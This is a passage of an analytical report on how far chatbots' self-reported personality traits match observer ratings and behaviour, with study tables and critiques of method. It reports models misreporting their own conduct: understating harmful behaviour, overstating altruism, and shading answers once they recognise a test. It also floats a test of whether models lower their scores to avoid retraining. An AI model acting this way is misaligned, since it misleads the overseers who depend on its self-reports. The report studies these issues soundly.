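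A trait can also exist without anyone judging it accurately. *Believing in one's abilities* presents the SOKA model as an extension of the Johari window, a diagram that sorts traits by whether the person, other people, both or neither can judge them accurately. If neither a chatbot nor its observers predict its behaviour, the trait may belong in the "neither" group, or there may be no trait. To tell these apart, researchers can randomly split each chatbot's conversations into two halves and measure the behaviour in both. If the chatbots rank in much the same order in both halves, there is a stable trait that neither they nor their observers have detected. If the order changes even with thousands of varied conversations, there is probably no such trait.

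### What would a direct test look like?

No study of chatbots appears to have deliberately varied both observability and evaluativeness. Contreras and Huang and Hadfi cite Vazire's model, but neither study was designed to test it. Contreras wrote the questionnaire to cover observable tendencies, using items that begin "I tend to" rather than "I feel", so it covers no inner traits on which a chatbot could have an advantage over observers. Huang and Hadfi used the standard Big Five and discussed how visible each trait was only after measuring agreement.

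In a better study, researchers would choose the traits in advance. *An English list of trait words including valence, social desirability, and observability* is a possible starting point because it contains people's ratings of how desirable many traits are and how easy they are to observe. It gives "talkative" as an example of a trait that is easy to observe and "intelligent" as one that is difficult. Because these ratings describe traits in people, researchers would need new ones for chatbots. They would also need a separate estimate of which traits are rewarded during post-training, which they could get by comparing models' self-descriptions before and after post-training, as Plisiecki and colleagues did.

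Chatbots also allow experiments that would be impossible with people. Nobody can change how much a person wants to be patient while leaving everything else the same, but a developer could train copies of one model with different rewards for calling themselves patient. Researchers could vary observability just as directly by giving some observers one transcript and others a hundred.

The desirability-only and text-source accounts would be the hardest to separate, because rewarding a self-description also teaches the model a text about itself. Researchers could add documents to the training data that describe the model wrongly but without praise or blame, for instance by stating that it rarely uses lists. If these documents distorted self-reports on neutral traits as much as on desirable ones, that would support the text-source account. The researchers would also have to measure the model's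 behaviour, since training on these documents may make it stop using lists.

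## Do chatbots shade their answers towards what is desirable?

According to the SOKA model, people judge themselves inaccurately on evaluative traits. What people consider desirable also affects chatbots' self-reports. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* by splitting a 100-item Big Five questionnaire into batches and varying the batch size from 1 to 20 items. They started a new session for each batch, so the model never saw its answers to earlier batches. A batch of twenty items gave the model much stronger evidence that it was taking a personality test than a single item did.

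GPT-4's scores on the 1-to-5 scale changed a great deal.

| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt | Change in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five traits moved in the desirable direction, by 1.20 standard deviations on average. A person with an average score who rose by that much would overtake about 38% of the population.

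The other models' scores shifted less. When the number of items per prompt rose from one to ten, GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.06 standard deviations, Llama 3's by 0.98, Claude 3 Opus's by 0.62, GPT-3.5's by 0.48 and Llama 2's by 0.18. Larger and newer models generally shifted more, and they were often better at recognising the test. After seeing five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 45% for GPT-3.5.

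A longer batch might change the answers for other reasons, such as a model keeping its answers consistent across items. Salecha and colleagues therefore also gave GPT-4 single items and told it they came from a Big Five survey. This had about the same effect as showing it five items at once, so recognising the test probably accounts for much of the shift.

The experiment doesn't show which answers were more accurate, because the researchers didn't compare them with GPT-4's behaviour. Most of its scores on items asked singly were close to 3, the middle of the scale, and those answers may have been noncommittal rather than honest. The results do show that researchers can change a model's self-reported personality without changing the model. Contreras, Plisiecki and colleagues, and Prama and colleagues all avoided most of this effect by asking one item at a time.

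### Newer models

These models are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models still describe themselves favourably. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 rated itself well above the human average on conscientiousness (4.69 against 3.55), openness and agreeableness, and well below it on neuroticism (2.11 against 3.04). Its extraversion was close to average. But GPT-5 may be more conscientious than most people, so favourable scores alone don't show a bias.

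Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, provide better evidence. They asked twelve models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, how often they would do certain things, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects, and how often "capable AI agents in general" would do the same. For harmful behaviour, the models' estimates for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Naming the model raised the estimates for getting answers right, which is desirable, and made no difference on a measure where neither high nor low scores are desirable.

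A model that thinks it behaves better than most AI agents could be right. But Blandfort and Pawar also measured what the models did, and the self-reports understated it. They added the comparison between the two kinds of question after seeing their results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test.

Newer chatbots also notice when someone is testing them. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), chatbots playing characters often remarked on it, and one complained of a "lightning round" of scenarios. The most vocal character was described as wary of exploitation. Recognition may therefore depend on the persona prompt as well as the model, in which case some characters might shade their answers more than others. This is tentative because the researchers ran each item only once per character.

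### Agreeing with everything

A model can also get a misleading score by agreeing with whatever it reads. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, found that models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The researchers measured this by reversing the scores on items such as "I am introverted", as is standard, and subtracting the average of these reversed scores from the average for the other items.

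Suppose a model answers 4 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Reversing the second answer gives 6 − 4 = 2, so the agree bias is 4 − 2 = 2. The extraversion score is the average of 4 and 2, which is 3. Agreeing with everything therefore pulls scores on a balanced questionnaire towards the middle, whereas a desirability bias pushes them towards one end.

Agree bias averaged close to zero among about a million people who had taken the test online, compared with 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 and 0.6 for GPT-4. GPT-4's value was higher than 89% of people's, which isn't unusual enough to rule out chance.

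Salecha and colleagues rewrote the questionnaire to check whether a tendency to agree with items could explain their result. In one version, agreeing with any item indicated more of the trait, and GPT-4's scores shifted by 0.76 points on average. In the other, agreeing always indicated less of the trait. If GPT-4 had simply agreed more when it saw more items, its scores on the four desirable traits should have fallen in this second version. The bias towards desirable answers remained, but the average shift was only 0.37 points.

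It isn't clear why reversing the items halved the effect. A tendency to agree with statements can't easily explain it, because the standard questionnaire, which mixes reversed and unreversed items, produced about as large a shift as the version without reversed items. The reversed items contained negations, which language models sometimes misread, so GPT-4 may have been worse at identifying the desirable answer.

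Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found that such response habits still dominate the differences between models. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to 56 models, including GPT-5.4 and several Claude models. People who agree that they worry about things tend to disagree that they keep their cool, so their average scores on these two kinds of neuroticism item correlate at −.82 before reverse-scoring. Among the models, the correlation was +.68, meaning that models that agreed more with one kind of item also tended to agree more with the opposite kind.

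Meyer and colleagues estimate the share of the differences that comes from response bias as (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is this correlation. For neuroticism, the share was 84% in models and 9% in people. Across all five traits, it ranged from 81% to 90% in models and from 9% to 16% in people. Most of the 56 models were fairly small open ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased, but the correlation between the two kinds of item was still positive among them.

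A simple tendency to please can't explain this bias, because some models leaned towards agreeing and others towards disagreeing. Meyer and colleagues also rule out desirability as an explanation. A model that shaded its answers towards calmness would agree that it keeps its cool and disagree that it worries, which would look like a real trait in their analysis. But the analysis covers only differences between models, so all 56 could have exaggerated their calmness by the same amount without affecting the result.

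In a test of the SOKA model, chatbots' tendency to agree with statements is easier to remove than their tendency to give desirable answers, because it cancels out if half the items are reversed. If few items are reversed, differences between chatbots' self-reports may mostly reflect how readily each one agrees with statements. A mismatch between self-reports and observers' ratings could then be mistaken for a blind spot when the questionnaire caused it.

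### When does flattery change the ranking?

A desirability bias doesn't cancel out in this way, but it doesn't always make self-reports less accurate. The invented example below shows five models' actual patience on a 1-to-5 scale, followed by three sets of self-ratings.

| Model | Actual patience | All add 1 | All add 2, up to a maximum of 5 | Each adds a different amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
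| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| D | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| E | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| **Average** | **3.0** | **4.0** | **4.7** | **4.0** |
| **Correlation with actual patience** | | **1.00** | **.88** | **.18** |

Adding one point to every rating leaves the ranking intact. If every model adds two points, C, D and E all score 5, the top of the scale, and become indistinguishable. The correlation falls only to .88 because A and B are still ranked correctly. With 2.5 extra points, only A scores below 5 and the correlation is .71. With three extra points, every model scores 5, so the correlation can't be calculated.

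Crowding also makes other errors more harmful. The standard deviation of the self-ratings falls from .71 when all models add one point to .40 when they add two. With the models closer together, a random error that was small compared with the differences between them can become large enough to change their order.

The last column shows the most damaging pattern, in which the models again overrate themselves by one point on average, but their self-ratings are now almost useless for telling which model is more patient. This most resembles the scatter in people's self-ratings of intelligence, except that people also underrate themselves and these models never do.

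Real models don't all shade their answers by the same amount. In Salecha and colleagues' experiment, going from one item to ten shifted GPT-4's scores by 0.71 points and Llama 2's by 0.12. Two models that gave identical answers to single items could therefore differ by more than half a point when given ten at once.

*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) compared how altruistic 24 models claimed to be with how often they made altruistic choices. On average, they claimed 77.5% and acted altruistically 65.6% of the time. Eighteen models overstated their altruism by more than five percentage points, five were within five points, and one understated it by more than five. Grok 4 Fast and GPT-4.1 mini both claimed 89% but acted altruistically 56% and 65% of the time, respectively. By contrast, the characters in Huang and Hadfi's study rated themselves as less agreeable than their observers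 did.

Chatbots' self-ratings also seem to crowd together. On agreeableness, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave themselves average scores of 4.24, 4.27 and 4.27, although people's scores have a standard deviation of 0.72. In an extreme case, Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama 3.3 70B how often it would give in to a user's objections in different school subjects. It answered 0% for every subject, so its answers couldn't show where it gave in more often.

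Crowding in the self-ratings could falsely confirm the SOKA model. If chatbots give themselves nearly the same score on desirable traits but not on neutral ones, self-other agreement will be lower on the desirable traits, as SOKA predicts. But this could happen even if all the chatbots exaggerated equally and none misjudged how it compares with the others. Researchers therefore need to report how much the self-ratings vary on each trait, as well as how strongly they correlate with observer ratings.

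### Making the model choose

A forced-choice questionnaire makes it harder to claim every desirable trait. The respondent chooses between statements that are about equally desirable but concern different traits, rather than rating each statement separately. For example, a model might have to choose whether it is more considerate or more organised.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families for answers shaded towards what is desirable. Each model played 50 characters with known Big Five profiles. As each character, it answered once as honestly as possible and once to make the best possible impression, using both rating scales and matched pairs of statements.

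When chatbots were instructed to impress, their answers on rating scales shifted significantly in the desirable direction in all 45 combinations of model and trait, but only 4 of the 45 shifts were significant with matched pairs. The honest answers also matched the characters' assigned profiles less closely with matched pairs than with rating scales. Most correlations with those profiles still stayed above .50, and some of the drop may be due to having 30 answers per character instead of 60.

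This is good evidence that matched pairs resist deliberate flattery, but it doesn't show how much models flatter themselves when not told to. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring this in *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*. They asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe themselves by ranking statements in groups of three. Extraversion scores were much lower than on rating scales, but agreeableness and conscientiousness scores stayed high.

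The high scores may mean that these models really are more agreeable than extraverted, or that the statements were matched too loosely on desirability. Li and colleagues allowed statements in a group to differ by up to two points on a ten-point scale, so a model could still pick the more flattering one. Okada and colleagues kept the difference below 0.2 points on a nine-point scale.

Rankings are also harder to score. If a respondent ranks kindness above tidiness, simple scoring adds a point for kindness and subtracts one for tidiness. The totals show which traits are strongest within one chatbot, but the SOKA model concerns which of several chatbots has more of the same trait. Okada and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates each trait on a common scale. Li and colleagues added up the ranks, so their scores are less suitable for comparing chatbots.

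No study in this report tested whether forced choice brings chatbots' self-reports closer to observers' ratings. It might, since *Is Self-knowledge and Action Consistent or Not* (2024) cites earlier research in which a graded forced-choice format gave slightly higher self-other agreement than rating scales.

### Motive or learned pattern?

Vazire attributes people's distorted self-ratings partly to motives, such as protecting their pride. The title of Stanford HAI's article about Salecha and colleagues' study, *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked*, suggests that models have a similar motive. The researchers are more careful in PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards*, where they describe models as "trying" to appear likable but put the verb in quotation marks.

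A model could give flattering answers without wanting anything. In *AI Tweaks Personality Tests to Appear More Likable*, Salecha attributes the effect to the final stage of training, when people choose which of a model's responses they prefer. If they prefer modest claims about bad behaviour and confident claims about good behaviour, the model will learn to make such claims.

Models may also have learned from ordinary text that people describe themselves favourably. *The Structure, Inflation, and Malleability In Large Language Models’ Representations* (Hu, Garcia-Arch and Korn, 2026), a conference study, examined how models represent people's judgements of themselves and others. The models reproduced people's tendency to judge themselves favourably but exaggerated it. Better prompts and real data corrected the exaggeration. A model that expects self-descriptions to be too flattering might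 make its own too flattering as well, although the study didn't test this.

Blandfort and Pawar's results fit a learned pattern somewhat better than a motive. On a test of dangerous behaviour, models denied everything when the question was in the first person, whichever model it named. A model protecting its own reputation would have no obvious reason to protect another's. Blandfort and Pawar also used a list experiment, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true without saying which. This lets people count an embarrassing statement as true without revealing that they did, but it didn't make the models' answers more informative.

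The models weren't entirely ignorant, however. When Blandfort and Pawar asked them which of two situations was more likely to lead to bad behaviour, their answers contained information that was missing from their flat denials. That could mean the models were concealing something, or that training had taught them to deny wrongdoing when asked directly. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that their experiments can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

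What the SOKA model should predict depends on why chatbots shade their answers. A flattering pattern that all models learned from the same kind of text might inflate their scores by similar amounts and leave the ranking of models unchanged. A motive to look good would be more likely to change the ranking, because some models may have more at stake than others.

Researchers could test for a motive by changing the consequences of the answers, for example by telling a model that its developer will retrain it if it scores too high on agreeableness. The model should then rate itself as less agreeable if it is motivated to avoid retraining, but not if it is only repeating a flattering pattern. This test wouldn't be conclusive, because a model could have learned from stories how a character in that position would answer. Researchers could reduce this problem by also suppressing the internal activity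 that represents the threat of retraining and checking whether the flattering answers return.

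## When a chatbot is given a personality, do observers see what it reports?

Chatbots usually describe themselves favourably, but a persona prompt can override this. A chatbot told that it is extremely unkind will report this in a questionnaire. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, made 500 chatbots with persona prompts and had a different person talk to each.

### 500 chatbots and 500 users

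All the chatbots were GPT-4o with different instructions. Zou and colleagues wrote 100 personality descriptions, each using five adjectives to make one Big Five trait very high or very low. One agreeable chatbot, for instance, was described as extremely kind, honest, trustful, unselfish and moral. They combined every description with five tasks: interviewing a job applicant, helping with problems in public service work, giving emotional support, planning a trip and teaching a topic.

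Each user talked with one chatbot, usually for eight or nine turns, and then rated it on a 15-item version of the BFI-2. The chatbots rated themselves on the same 15 items, on the full BFI-2 and on a third, 120-item questionnaire. The three sets of self-ratings correlated with each other at about .85, so the choice of questionnaire made little difference.

Averaged over the three questionnaires, agreement between chatbots and users was .58 for agreeableness, .33 for neuroticism, .24 for conscientiousness, .23 for openness and .20 for extraversion. In people, agreement is usually highest for extraversion and often lowest for agreeableness, the opposite of the pattern here. The SOKA model doesn't predict this reversal, because agreeableness is the most evaluative of the five traits and so should be the one that chatbots misjudge in themselves.

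A simpler explanation is that the prompts changed what the chatbots said about themselves much more than how they behaved. Zou and colleagues report the users' average ratings and how far the self-ratings differed from them, which is enough to calculate both changes. The table covers the chatbots whose instructions mentioned the trait, and its self-ratings use the 15 items that users also answered.

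| Trait | Self-rating, low prompt | Self-rating, high prompt | Users' rating, low prompt | Users' rating, high prompt | Gap in users' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 1.02 | 5.00 | 1.69 | 4.11 | 2.42 |
| Neuroticism | 1.00 | 4.99 | 1.79 | 2.76 | 0.97 |
| Extraversion | 1.00 | 4.90 | 3.27 | 4.00 | 0.73 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.01 | 4.95 | 3.55 | 4.14 | 0.59 |
| Openness | 1.02 | 4.95 | 3.29 | 3.75 | 0.47 |

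The chatbots' self-ratings ran from one end of the scale to the other on every trait, but users saw a similar range only in agreeableness. They rated chatbots meant to be extremely unconscientious at 3.55, above the middle of the scale, and those meant to be extremely neurotic at 2.76, below it. Zou and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o suppresses anxious behaviour during tasks, even when instructed to show it.

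The differences between tasks fit this explanation too. The next table compares the gap in users' ratings with self-other agreement for two traits.

| Task | Extraversion: gap | Extraversion: agreement | Conscientiousness: gap | Conscientiousness: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public service | 1.44 | .40 | 1.14 | .44 |
| Travel planning | 1.17 | .28 | 1.40 | .39 |
| Job interview | 0.30 | .19 | 0.40 | .28 |
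| Social support | 0.43 | .03 | −0.04 | −.03 |
| Guided learning | 0.30 | .05 | 0.03 | .03 |

Carelessness that would annoy someone planning a trip may be hard to notice in a chatbot offering comfort. In the social support task, users rated the careless and careful chatbots about equally conscientious. Across all 25 combinations of trait and task, the gap in users' ratings correlates with agreement at .91, or .87 without agreeableness. This is partly arithmetic, since the same user ratings go into both measures, but it does show that agreement was high where the prompt visibly changed behaviour and low where it didn't.

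Extraversion is the only trait that doesn't fit the pattern. Users noticed the extraversion prompts somewhat more than the conscientiousness and openness prompts, yet agreement was lowest on extraversion. This is probably because only 100 of the 500 chatbots had instructions about extraversion, while the agreement figure covers all 500. We can estimate agreement for those 100 separately. Their self-ratings took almost only two values, so the correlation is about half the gap in users' ratings divided by the standard deviation of those ratings. For extraversion that is .36 / .89, or about .41. The same calculation gives .78 for agreeableness, .47 for neuroticism and a little under .30 for the other two traits, so the traits rank in nearly the same order by agreement as by gap.

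The other 400 chatbots must therefore have lowered the result for extraversion. A chatbot told only that it is anxious might also rate itself as shy, without talking any less. Zou and colleagues found that most traits were more strongly correlated with each other in the self-ratings than in the users' ratings, as we would expect if the chatbots were filling in the rest of a character from a few adjectives.

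#### How good were the users?

Some of the disagreement may also come from errors in the users' ratings. Only one user rated each chatbot, so we can't tell how well two users would have agreed, or how high the correlations could have been.

Zou and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to predict users' ratings from conversation transcripts, then tested it on the fifth of the conversations held out from training. Its predictions correlated with the real ratings at .77 for agreeableness, .52 for conscientiousness, .40 for neuroticism, .32 for openness and .28 for extraversion. The chatbots' self-reports of conscientiousness correlated with users' ratings at only .24, so the transcripts contained a good deal of evidence about how conscientious a chatbot would seem, most of which was not reflected in the self-reports. For extraversion, the transcripts predicted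 the ratings hardly better than the self-reports did. Perhaps the users disagreed about what an outgoing travel planner is like.

The users' ratings may also partly reflect how much they liked the chatbot. In the travel task, users who rated the chatbot as more conscientious also reported a much better experience (a correlation of .76), while the chatbots' own conscientiousness ratings had almost no relation to users' experience (.04). Zou and colleagues treat this difference as evidence against the self-reports. But each user rated the chatbot's conscientiousness and their own experience one straight after the other, and someone who has just received a good itinerary may call the chatbot both pleasant and dependable. Connelly and Ones raised the same worry about friends' ratings of people's agreeableness.

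### Fifteen observers who are also chatbots

Huang and Hadfi found far higher agreement with the same model. Across 100 characters, agreement between self-ratings and the average rating from 15 simulated observers was about .90 for conscientiousness, about .85 for extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, and .65 for openness.

Several differences in design could explain why this is so much higher than in the study by Zou and colleagues. An average of 15 ratings contains much less noise than a single rating. Huang and Hadfi also gave all 100 characters instructions about each of the five traits, at a level from 1 to 6. And the characters varied more than people do. If half of the people in a study were extremely shy and the other half extremely outgoing, their friends' ratings would closely match their own too.

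The observers and the characters were also the same model. For conscientiousness, the assigned level correlated at .95 with the self-ratings and at .85 with the observers' ratings. If the two sets of ratings had only that level in common, they would correlate at .81, the product of those two figures. They correlated at .90, so they must have had something else in common. It could be a shared error, such as GPT-4o's idea of which traits go together. It could also be a real difference between characters that the level leaves out, because two characters with the same level received different adjectives.

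Huang and Hadfi checked the model observers against people by having human raters read five dialogues per character and fill in the same questionnaire. The first two columns of the table cover all 100 characters, and the last three cover the comparison with human raters.

| Trait | Assigned level and self | Assigned level and model observers | Human raters and self | Human raters and model observers | Two human raters |
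|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .95 | .84 | .79 | .76 | .73 |
| Agreeableness | .94 | .84 | .63 | .85 | .59 |
| Conscientiousness | .95 | .85 | .47 | .43 | .69 |
| Neuroticism | .93 | .86 | .22 | .42 | .45 |
| Openness | .97 | .55 | −.25 | .48 | .31 |

Huang and Hadfi conclude that observers' ratings match human judgement better than self-ratings do, but this held only for agreeableness, neuroticism and openness. Self-ratings did slightly better for extraversion and conscientiousness. People rated only 16 characters, so the correlation of −.25 between self-ratings and people's ratings of openness is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −.66 to .28. We shouldn't conclude from it that characters who called themselves open seemed less open to people.

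### Does visibility explain the pattern?

Huang and Hadfi explain the differences between traits by how visible each one is. Openness consists largely of imagination and curiosity, which are hard to see, and this would explain why observers agreed least with the characters about it. Huang and Hadfi admit that neuroticism doesn't fit, because it is also supposed to be hard to see, but agreement on it was about as high as on extraversion.

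They slightly misread the research on people in two places. They say that people and observers agree most on conscientiousness, but in Connelly and Ones's averages it comes second to extraversion. They also say that evaluative traits are hard for observers to judge, whereas Vazire's model predicts that observers judge these traits better than the person does.

The exception for neuroticism may come from the study's design. A separate model wrote the situations for the conversations, with instructions to make them reveal the character's personality and to name the Big Five traits each one tested. Anxious characters were therefore much more likely to face situations that would make them anxious than anxious people are in an ordinary week. Huang and Hadfi thus supplied what Funder calls relevance, which strangers usually lack. The prompt also told the characters to reflect their personality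 in their replies, whereas anxious people often try to hide their anxiety.

The observers also had 75 conversations with each character in total. Agreement on conscientiousness rose sharply with the first five observers, but agreement on neuroticism took more than seven to reach .85, as we would expect of a trait that shows only faintly in each conversation.

The human raters, who read only five dialogues, agreed with the self-ratings most on extraversion and least on neuroticism and openness, roughly as observability would predict. They also agreed least with each other on those two traits, but that doesn't fully explain the result. After we correct for this by dividing each correlation by its ceiling, extraversion rises to about .86 and neuroticism only to .28. Neuroticism may therefore be an exception only for language-model observers with a lot to read, although 16 characters are too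 few to be confident about this.

Neither study's observers saw the chatbots in ordinary use. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a judge in a study like Huang and Hadfi's sees only the conversation the researchers elicited. How observable a trait is therefore depends partly on the situations the researchers chose, as the large differences between Zou and colleagues' five tasks also suggest.

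### Who is wrong about agreeableness?

The characters in Huang and Hadfi's study rated their own agreeableness 0.91 points (1.07 standard deviations) lower than the observers did. They also rated themselves 0.39 points lower on conscientiousness. On the other three traits, the averages differed by no more than 0.20 points. The agreeableness gap also appeared with two other models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3. Showing all 50 questionnaire items at once didn't remove the gap, although Salecha and colleagues had found that models describe themselves more favourably when given more items at a time.

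Huang and Hadfi suggest that post-training has biased the characters' self-reports. But it would be odd if training a model to please people made it describe itself as less agreeable. Their own example suggests another explanation. Ethan, a character given the lowest possible level of agreeableness, rated himself at 1.7, while the observers' average was 3.0. When Jacob, his mentor at work, asked him how to divide up a project's resources, Ethan suggested sticking with the current approach and apologised for not being more help. He comes across as timid and unimaginative, but not unpleasant.

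Ethan's self-rating matched his instructions, and the observers' ratings matched his behaviour. If he is typical, post-training caused the gap by keeping the characters' behaviour friendly, not by distorting their self-reports. The human raters' scores for agreeableness were closer to the observers' (0.47 points away on average) than to the characters' own (1.19 points), so the observers weren't simply being generous.

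This reverses Vazire's account of desirable traits, in which the distortion lies in people's self-image rather than their behaviour. A chatbot given a persona prompt can describe itself as unflatteringly as the prompt requires, while its behaviour stays closer to what the developer wanted. Chatbots prompted to be neurotic, which users found fairly calm, also fit this pattern.

Agreeableness is harder to explain, because Zou and colleagues' disagreeable chatbots did behave disagreeably, with an average rating of 1.69 from users. The prompts for those chatbots may have been stronger. Each prompt covered a single trait, used "extremely" with every adjective, and named the trait both before and after the task description. Ethan's prompt listed 15 adjectives for five traits in random order, and some of the adjectives for other traits, such as low extraversion, may have made him meek.

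### Personality in social media posts

A third study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023), found that prompted traits show clearly in what models write. The researchers developed the method that Zou and colleagues later borrowed, which combines trait adjectives with words such as "very" and "extremely". They described 2,250 simulated people, each with one Big Five trait set to one of nine levels and a few biographical details, such as a favourite holiday. Four models, including GPT-4o, played each person, answering a 300-item questionnaire and writing social media posts. Software designed to judge people's personality from their writing then scored the posts.

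The questionnaire scores correlated with the scores from the posts at an average of .67 across the five traits and four models, compared with .38 for people. The trait levels assigned in the prompts also predicted the posts well. For GPT-4o, the assigned level correlated with the score from the posts at .89 for agreeableness, .83 for extraversion, .82 for openness, .81 for conscientiousness and .74 for neuroticism.

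So GPT-4o can express extraversion in a way that others can detect, even though the users in Zou and colleagues' study hardly noticed it. The task probably matters most. A job interviewer has to ask questions whether shy or outgoing, but someone writing a post can choose any subject and tone, and someone writing a story has similar freedom. Communications of the ACM's *Do You Think the Chatbot Likes Me?* describes an experiment in which Hang Jiang and colleagues had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write stories as characters with assigned personalities. Human readers could generally tell whether the writer was supposed to be extraverted or agreeable, but had more trouble with conscientiousness. They also guessed less accurately when they knew that an AI had written the story. Zou and colleagues' users knew they were talking with an AI, which may have lowered their accuracy too.

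A social media post is also closer to a self-report than a conversation about train times is, because posts are often about the writer's own feelings and plans. When one of the models, Google's Flan-PaLM, played extremely neurotic people, its most frequent words included "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous". A model that writes this has described itself as neurotic, so it isn't surprising that its questionnaire answers agree. The model might still not seem nervous to somebody who asked it to plan a trip.

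Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that one-off posts give only a partial picture, and they call for tests with longer dialogues. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025), Serapio-García says that a chatbot can rate itself as very agreeable in a questionnaire and still behave aggressively in real tasks with the same prompts.

### The answers were in the prompt

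All three studies are flawed as tests of self-knowledge because the chatbot can read its assigned personality while it answers the questionnaire. Zou and colleagues put the personality description at the start of every question and told the chatbot to "respond in a way that matches this description". Huang and Hadfi's questionnaire prompts also repeated each character's list of adjectives.

An actor could do the same if a director gave her a card saying her character is extremely lazy and irresponsible, then asked her to fill in a personality questionnaire as that character. She would give the right answers before the first rehearsal. Her answers would show that she understood the card, but not how she would play the part, let alone what she is like herself. If the audience later found the character rather hard-working, the problem would be her performance, not her self-knowledge.

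The correlations of .93 to .97 between assigned levels and self-ratings in Huang and Hadfi's study therefore don't measure self-accuracy in Vazire's sense, which requires an independent criterion. The chatbot's behaviour would be one, but neither questionnaire prompt included any of the chatbot's conversations. The chatbot had to describe its behaviour without a record of it, and the easiest way to do that was to answer as if it had followed its instructions.

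The flaw also changes what agreement measures. When the self-reports copy the prompt almost perfectly on every trait, agreement depends almost entirely on whether the prompt shows in the chatbot's behaviour and whether observers notice. Ranking the traits by agreement then gives some indication of how observable they are in that setting. It does not test whether the chatbot has an advantage in judging its inner traits, because the chatbot only had to repeat the prompt. It also does not test whether chatbots misjudge desirable traits, because the prompt determines whether the self-description is flattering.

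These results fit the text-source account, because the self-reports were wrong about the chatbots' behaviour wherever the prompt was. But the account was almost certain to fit, because the chatbots could see the description and were told to match it. A chatbot with no such description would be a harder test for the account.

Researchers could keep the advantages of persona prompts and still learn something about self-knowledge by giving the same description to a different model and asking it to predict how the first chatbot behaves. If its predictions were as accurate as the chatbot's self-report, the self-report would contain nothing that the description didn't. Alternatively, researchers could train the personality into copies of a model, using examples of behaviour that never mention a trait, and then ask for self-ratings with no description in the prompt. The models that learned to write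 insecure code and then reported doing so show that this can work for a single habit. With a hundred copies that differed on all five traits, researchers could compare the self-ratings with the copies' behaviour, and a high correlation could not come from reading a description in the prompt.

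## Do self-reports predict what a chatbot does in a task?

The SOKA model concerns accuracy, so the best test of a chatbot's self-report is what the chatbot does. Raters may misjudge a chatbot because they like it, but no one has to judge its personality to count how often it changes its answer when a user objects.

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared questionnaire answers with behaviour in 12 chatbots, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several Llama and Qwen models. The chatbots filled in a Big Five questionnaire and one on self-regulation, which covers self-control and sticking to goals. They also did four tasks adapted from psychology.

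| Task | What the chatbot does | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some cards earn points and others lose them | Risk-taking |
| Word sorting | Matches pleasant and unpleasant words with social groups | Implicit bias |
| Factual questions | Answers, states its confidence, then states its confidence again on review | Honesty about what it knows |
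| Moral dilemmas | Answers, then answers again after a user takes the opposite view | Sycophancy |

Han and colleagues also gave the questionnaires to six models before and after post-training. Afterwards, the models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their scores varied less from run to run. The scores also correlated with each other more as they do in people. For example, higher self-regulation went with higher conscientiousness and lower neuroticism.

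The chatbots' tidy self-reported profiles predicted their behaviour poorly. Han and colleagues used research on people to decide which traits should go with which behaviour, such as agreeableness with giving in to others. About 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant, and only 52% of those were in the expected direction, when chance would give 50%. Qwen3-235B was the only chatbot whose links matched the human pattern reliably more often than chance (82%). GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%.

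If self-reports and behaviour were unrelated, we would expect only about 5% of the links to be significant. Perhaps the settings that Han and colleagues varied, such as the system prompt, changed both the self-reports and the behaviour, but not in a way that resembles human personality.

Persona prompts changed chatbots' self-reports much more than their behavior. When Han and colleagues told chatbots to be agreeable, each standard deviation of self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds that a chatbot had received the prompt by about 37 to 81, depending on the wording. Each standard deviation of sycophantic behavior multiplied those odds by only 0.95 to 1.38. Prompts for self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire answers but not behavior in the card game.

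### Were these the right behaviours?

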